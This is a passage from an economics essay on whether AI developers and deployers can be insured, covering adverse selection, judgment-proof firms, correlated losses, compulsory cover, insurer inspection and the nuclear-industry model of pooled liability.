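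Limited capacity also makes hidden risk more harmful. Suppose that in the running example no insurer will cover more than 10 of the loss of 75. High-risk buyers can then get 10 of cover for a premium of 4. To stop them from taking the cheaper low-risk policy, insurers must cut its cover from 16.21 to about 4.2, less than half of the 10 they are willing to sell. Low-risk buyers would then prefer a pooling contract whenever high-risk buyers make up less than about 32% of the market, compared with 18.6% before, so the market has no equilibrium over a wider range.

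### Do developers want the cover?

The buyers in the model are risk-averse, so they would always buy full cover at a fair premium. A company with a lot of cash has much less reason to buy it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. Suppose Anthropic faced a one-in-five chance of losing $300 million and valued wealth by its square root, as the buyers in the example do. The fair premium would be $60 million, and Anthropic would pay only about $28,000 more than that to avoid the risk. No insurer could cover its running costs with such a small margin.

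This calculation probably understates demand. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, by Mowshowitz's count, so not all of its cash is spare. Customers may require their suppliers to carry insurance, and directors want cover against personal lawsuits. But these reasons for buying insurance have little to do with how risky a developer's models are, which weakens the link between risk and demand that adverse selection depends on.

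Very large losses weaken demand for a different reason. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause has too little incentive to take care or to buy liability insurance. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and a one-in-five chance of causing harm worth 300. Without insurance, it loses everything if the harm occurs and keeps 100 otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.8 × √100 = 8, the same as if it had 64 for certain, so it would pay at most 36 to remove the risk. Full liability cover costs 60 at a fair premium. Only 20 of that protects the firm's own assets, and the other 40 pays for compensation its victims would otherwise never receive. The firm therefore goes uninsured, even though it is risk-averse and the price is fair. In this example, it would buy full cover only if the possible harm were below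 180.

A frontier developer therefore has little reason to insure losses it can easily absorb, or losses far beyond what it could pay. It should most want to insure losses that would severely damage it without bankrupting it.

Deployers fit the assumption better because most have far smaller reserves. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Survey answers may overstate what companies would actually pay, but these suggest that deployers want cover.

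### Safety is a choice

Buyers in the Rothschild–Stiglitz model can't change their accident probability, but AI developers can affect theirs through how much they test an AI model, whom they give access and when they release it. Safer choices cost money. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned investors that it may delay or restrict a release if evaluations show that more testing is needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position. If an insurer paid for the harm caused by releasing too early, the developer would gain less by waiting, a problem known as moral hazard.

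For now, low coverage limits reduce moral hazard. A developer with $300 million of cover would still pay 90% of a $3 billion claim. Moral hazard would grow if insurers sold the much larger policies the industry hopes for. Deployers, who also choose their safeguards, can already have a high share of their losses covered.

Risk can change during a policy even if nobody becomes careless. Trout and co-authors note that the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. An insurer may therefore end up covering a very different system from the one it examined, although losses don't necessarily grow in proportion to task length. What the buyer knew about its own risk when it signed also goes out of date.

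### Losses that strike together

Rothschild and Stiglitz restrict their model to risks that insurers can diversify, and in a footnote they give nuclear war, flood and plague as examples of risks they exclude.

In the running example, a low-risk customer with full cover costs an insurer 15 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. If an insurer has 10,000 such customers and their accidents are independent, the standard deviation of its average payout falls to 0.30 per customer. If the correlation between any two customers' losses is just 0.1, the standard deviation falls only to about 9.5, and adding more customers barely reduces it further. The insurer must then hold a large reserve for bad years and charge customers for the cost of holding it.

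AI losses could easily be correlated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the enterprise market for access to foundation models, and a flaw in one model could harm thousands of firms at once. Kalinich told Criddle and Harris that insurers can't afford to pay for "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Trout and co-authors expect private insurers to provide limited cover for catastrophes costing less than roughly $50 billion, such as a repeat of the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, which cost the US tens of billions of dollars. Above that threshold, they expect virtually no private cover for what they call societal-scale risks, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control over an AI system. For comparison, they put US losses at about $150 billion for the September 11 attacks and $20 trillion for COVID-19. Anthropic's reported cash is more than twice the $50 billion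 threshold, so if their estimate is right, private insurers would offer little cover for losses too large for the company to pay from its cash.

Trout and co-authors suggest that deployers' insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. The remaining losses, such as those from a firm's own configuration mistakes, are closer to independent, so insurers can pool them. But the two causes are often impossible to tell apart without detailed technical logs. The exclusion also leaves deployers exposed when a faulty model causes the loss, because their insurer won't pay and their contract with the developer may limit the developer's liability to a year's fees.

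CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental reason that AI is hard to insure. That is plausible for deployers, but for frontier developers the size and correlation of losses look like the bigger obstacle, because both would remain even if an insurer knew each developer's risk exactly.

| Assumption in the model | Frontier developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers know more about their risk than insurers | Partly: they have private test results, but their models surprise them | Mostly: insurers struggle to see their safeguards |
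| Many buyers and free entry | Poor fit: few buyers and scarce capacity | Fair fit: many buyers and some new insurers |
| Risk-averse buyers | Weak for small losses and for those beyond the firm's assets | Good fit for most |
| Fixed risk | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Losses that insurers can pool | Poor fit, especially above $50 billion | Fair fit if policies exclude failures of the underlying model |

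## Can compulsory insurance, inspection or state cover make AI developers insurable?

Gabriel Weil and Cristian Trout both want insurers to police AI developers, starting from liability. A developer that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to prevent it. But no developer can pay out more than it owns, so the law would also require it to hold insurance, which ensures that there is money for victims. The insurer could then protect its own capital by inspecting developers' safeguards, charging careless developers more and refusing to cover the worst.

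Inspection by insurers has worked before, according to Trout's (2026) account of workplace accidents in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. US states made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout expects insurers to supplement regulators, not replace them.

Little of this is law for AI. In the United States, people injured by an AI system can sue the developer under ordinary tort law, but they usually have to show negligence or a defective product. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires major developers to report their safeguards to the state. An earlier California bill would have assigned liability for some catastrophes more clearly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Federal legislation has largely stalled, though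 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from December 9, 2026. It extends liability without proof of fault to defective software, including AI, but doesn't require developers to buy insurance.

In late November, Anthropic's chief executive set out what the company wants from Congress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Neither liability nor compulsory insurance is among them.

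### What a mandate does to safe and risky buyers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* claims that compulsory insurance eliminates adverse selection and so keeps premiums down. The example from the first section shows how far this is true. In that example, low-risk buyers have a one-in-five chance of losing 75, and high-risk buyers have a two-in-five chance.

Suppose the law makes everyone buy full cover at one price, and a tenth of buyers are high-risk. The premium is 16.50, so everyone ends up with 83.50. A rival insurer can no longer lure low-risk buyers away with a smaller policy, because selling one is illegal. Both groups do better than under the separating contracts, which wouldn't last when so few buyers are high-risk.

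But low-risk buyers now pay 1.50 more than their fair premium, and this subsidy grows with the share of high-risk buyers. Once more than 14.4% of buyers are high-risk, low-risk buyers prefer the separating contracts, and above 26.7% they prefer no insurance. If half of buyers are high-risk, the premium is 22.50 and everyone has 77.50, while a low-risk buyer with no insurance has the equivalent of 81. A mandate therefore stops safe firms from leaving the market, but it makes them subsidise risky firms.

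A less strict mandate requires only partial cover and lets buyers top it up. With 20% high-risk buyers, the law could require everyone to buy 22 of cover at the pooled price of 5.28. High-risk buyers would then add 53 of cover for 21.20, a fair price for their risk, and low-risk buyers would add about 8.6 for 1.72. Both groups would be better off than with the separating contracts, because the compulsory layer slightly subsidises high-risk buyers, which makes the low-risk top-up less tempting to them. Competition can't remove this subsidy because nobody can leave the compulsory layer.

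| Share of high-risk buyers | Separating contracts (low-risk / high-risk) | Compulsory full cover (everyone) | Best compulsory partial cover with top-up (low-risk / high-risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.84 / 70 | 83.50 | 83.73 / 79.26 |
| 20% | 82.84 / 70 | 82.00 | 82.98 / 73.52 |
| 50% | 82.84 / 70 | 77.50 | No version helps both |

Partial cover can help both groups of buyers only when high-risk buyers make up less than 26.0% of the market. Below that same threshold, an insurer could upset the separating contracts by offering a subsidised pair. Nobody knows what share of AI deployers is high-risk, so we can't tell which row of the table applies to them.

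The calculation matters less for frontier developers, because an insurer could price each one separately, and a mandate with individual prices involves little subsidy. But if insurers can price each developer's risk, hidden risk is a weak reason for a mandate.

### Protecting people who aren't buyers

These figures include only buyers' gains and losses, but the strongest reasons for compulsory liability insurance concern their victims. The firm from the previous section has assets of 100 and a one-in-five chance of causing harm worth 300. If a precaution costing 25 would halve that chance, it would prevent harm worth 30 on average and so be worth taking. But the firm can't lose more than its 100, and without insurance it would pay at most 21 for the precaution.

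If the firm must now buy full liability cover and the insurer can see whether it takes the precaution, the premium is 60 without it and 30 with it, so the firm saves 30 by spending 25. If the insurer can't see, the premium is the same either way, so the firm won't spend anything on the precaution. It would skip even a version costing 15, which it would have bought when uninsured, and in that case compulsory insurance has made it more dangerous. Steven Shavell showed more generally in a 2005 paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem*, that full compulsory cover leads to the right level of care when insurers can observe care, but can reduce care when they can't.

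Trout's 2024 paper has another argument, which doesn't depend on the firm running out of money. The developers furthest ahead are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks. A premium due this year is harder for an optimistic founder to ignore than a lawsuit that may never come. This seems right, but it assumes the insurer is less optimistic than the founder.

### Inspection

A reliable inspection would solve the adverse selection problem in the 1976 model, because low-risk buyers could prove that their risk is low and get full cover at a fair price. In the example, that proof is worth up to 2.16 to each of them.

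Imperfect inspections are much less useful on their own. Suppose 30% of firms are high-risk, and a public test passes every low-risk firm but catches only half of the high-risk ones. Of the firms that pass, 17.6% are still high-risk. The separating contracts don't depend on that share, so low-risk firms get no more cover. The test also removes the market's equilibrium, because a pooling contract can upset the separating ones when the high-risk share is below 18.6%. Under compulsory full cover, the same test helps. Firms that pass pay 17.65 instead of 19.50, firms that fail pay 30, and low-risk firms now prefer the mandate to being uninsured.

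Several proposals for insuring deployers would have insurers check the AI system instead of relying on a questionnaire. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) would cover a firm only if it runs its system at a decision threshold the insurer approves. Software can enforce this threshold, so the insurer can observe it, and a firm that prefers its own threshold keeps all of its liability. But few AI agents have a single setting that determines most of their risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) suggests pricing agents on their recorded behaviour, because a flat price causes adverse selection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* would have insurers use test scores in place of the claims data they lack. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify firms' safeguards.

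Frontier developers started admitting inspectors in autumn 2026. Anthropic (October 2026) said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Amodei notes that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

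These evaluators can see some of what an insurer most wants to know, including a company's unpublished results. But they don't work for insurers, and a report on a model's behaviour doesn't give the probability of a billion-dollar claim. Each company also negotiated its own terms, which makes the findings hard to compare. An insurer could make the unredacted report a condition of cover, and developers would find it hard to refuse if a mandate required them to buy from that insurer.

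Insurers can also offer to make customers safer, for example by testing their systems or helping them contain an incident. In *Risk Design*, Chan (2026) models insurance contracts that include prevention and finds that the best prevention package may attract the buyers most likely to need it. Competing insurers may then have to weaken the prevention, stop separating the risk types, or subsidise high-risk customers. The problem arises only when high-risk buyers value prevention more than low-risk buyers do.

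An insurer with an excellent safety team could plausibly end up with the least safe AI deployers as customers. A careful bank already has staff who test its AI agents and would pay little for an insurer's help, while a company with no such staff would find the help valuable. However, Chan finds that broader coverage can increase prevention, because an insurer that pays more of the losses saves more when they are prevented. A single insurer covering everyone under a mandate would also have no rivals that could leave it with the riskier customers.

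### What cyber insurers managed to do

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, the best-known sceptics, use the history of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to argue that insurers probably won't price cover for AI risks "in ways that encourage firms to reduce those risks" (quoted by Trout). Cyber premiums depend heavily on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and sector, and much less on how good its security is.

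Insurers sometimes make security worse. After a breach, some provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. Trout acknowledges this problem and thinks only disclosure rules and clearer liability can fix it.

Trout's main reply is that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. CSIS is more skeptical, saying that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. Even if Trout is right about recent practice, AI insurers don't have 20 years to make similar improvements.

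Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, US insurers' cyber losses were only 32.4% of premiums. Loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021, but Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic and notes that they have since come back down. The paper acknowledges that part of the profit comes from excluding or limiting catastrophic losses.

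Profitability doesn't answer the objection, though. A premium that is right only on average is the pooled premium of the example, under which safe firms pay for risky ones and nobody saves money by being careful. Trout concedes that the aggregate figures are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers, and makes a narrower claim. Even a crude premium rises with the scale of a company's operations, so it would discourage developers from deploying models too fast and too widely. That is a benefit if the main problem is a race for market share. But a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size would save the same amount by slowing down.

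### Cover for catastrophes

Trout's 2025 paper compares two mandates. The worse one would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude catastrophes. Large companies would meet the requirement through captive insurers they own, and little would change. The better one would require only the few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer other than their own captive.

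Nobody sells such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, but cover above about $500 million would probably be unavailable. Trout therefore wants policymakers to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. If developers didn't form one, the government could force insurers to create a joint underwriting association, which pools capital from many insurers to cover a risk that none wants to take on alone.

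A $2 billion policy would do little to fix the judgment-proof problem because it is small next to Anthropic's reported cash. It would add little to what the company could pay victims of a catastrophe, or to what it stands to lose by causing one. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* itself says that the cap on liability, and the insurance behind it, should be well above what the developer could pay. The better argument for the 2025 design is that it would create an institution whose only job is to study these risks.

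A mutual has some advantages over an ordinary insurer in dealing with hidden risk. Its members understand the technology, could lend it engineers, and would suffer if a reckless member caused an accident. But with only a handful of members, it couldn't spread a very large loss far. It also couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer, because the McCarran–Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from claims of boycott. It would need the right to charge dangerous members high premiums, and those members could vote against them.

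Nuclear power is the model for compulsory insurance, inspection and state cover. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators must carry liability insurance, which they buy from American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association. Since 2024, the requirement has been $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. The two layers add up to about $16 billion, and operators' liability is capped at that total. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065.

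American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds surcharges based on what it finds. The surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports, which suggests that they reflect real differences in safety. Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000. According to Trout, the later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure.

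The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. The institute once told a utility's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

AI would be harder to insure this way. A reactor runs for decades on much the same design, and its operator already answers to a federal licensing body, whereas AI models can change completely within a year. The nuclear pool also relies on nearly a hundred reactors to fund its second layer. If five AI developers had to fund a layer of the same size, each would have to pledge more than $3 billion, although the richest could afford it. The nuclear layer charges every reactor the same whatever its safety record, so in the 1976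 model it is a pooling contract, which survives because nobody may leave.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop increases capacity, but it doesn't reveal which developers are risky, and it weakens their incentives to reduce risk unless they pay for it according to their risk. The government's old nuclear scheme, for example, set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could reduce the fee only by building a smaller plant.

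*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a state scheme with better prices. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run of a model above a certain amount of computing power. The fees would be based on a yearly survey in which experts, including developers, estimate the chances of various disasters. Respondents would also predict each other's answers, and would earn a bonus for giving answers that turned out more common than people predicted. In theory, this makes answering honestly the best strategy for anyone who expects most other respondents to be honest.

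Developers would still want to understate the risk to keep their fees down. Trout's solution is to ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so its answers affect only its rivals' fees. This uses developers' private knowledge without requiring them to hand over secrets. But the few companies involved could easily agree to understate each other's risk, and Trout relies on fines and whistleblower rewards to prevent this. A survey also can't provide information that nobody has.

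In a 2024 proposal that Trout summarises, Weil would have courts price the risk by adding punitive damages when a developer causes a harm that is correlated with a risk too large to insure. The developer that caused the harm would pay these damages, so nobody would need to know its risk type in advance. Trout objects that such harms may be rare, that juries would be guessing at the correlation, and that punitive damages on this scale may violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause. Developers might also decide that it is more worthwhile to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

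The fee scheme couldn't insure against existential catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges in a footnote. A government couldn't compensate anyone afterwards, so for such risks the fee would just be a tax on dangerous training runs.
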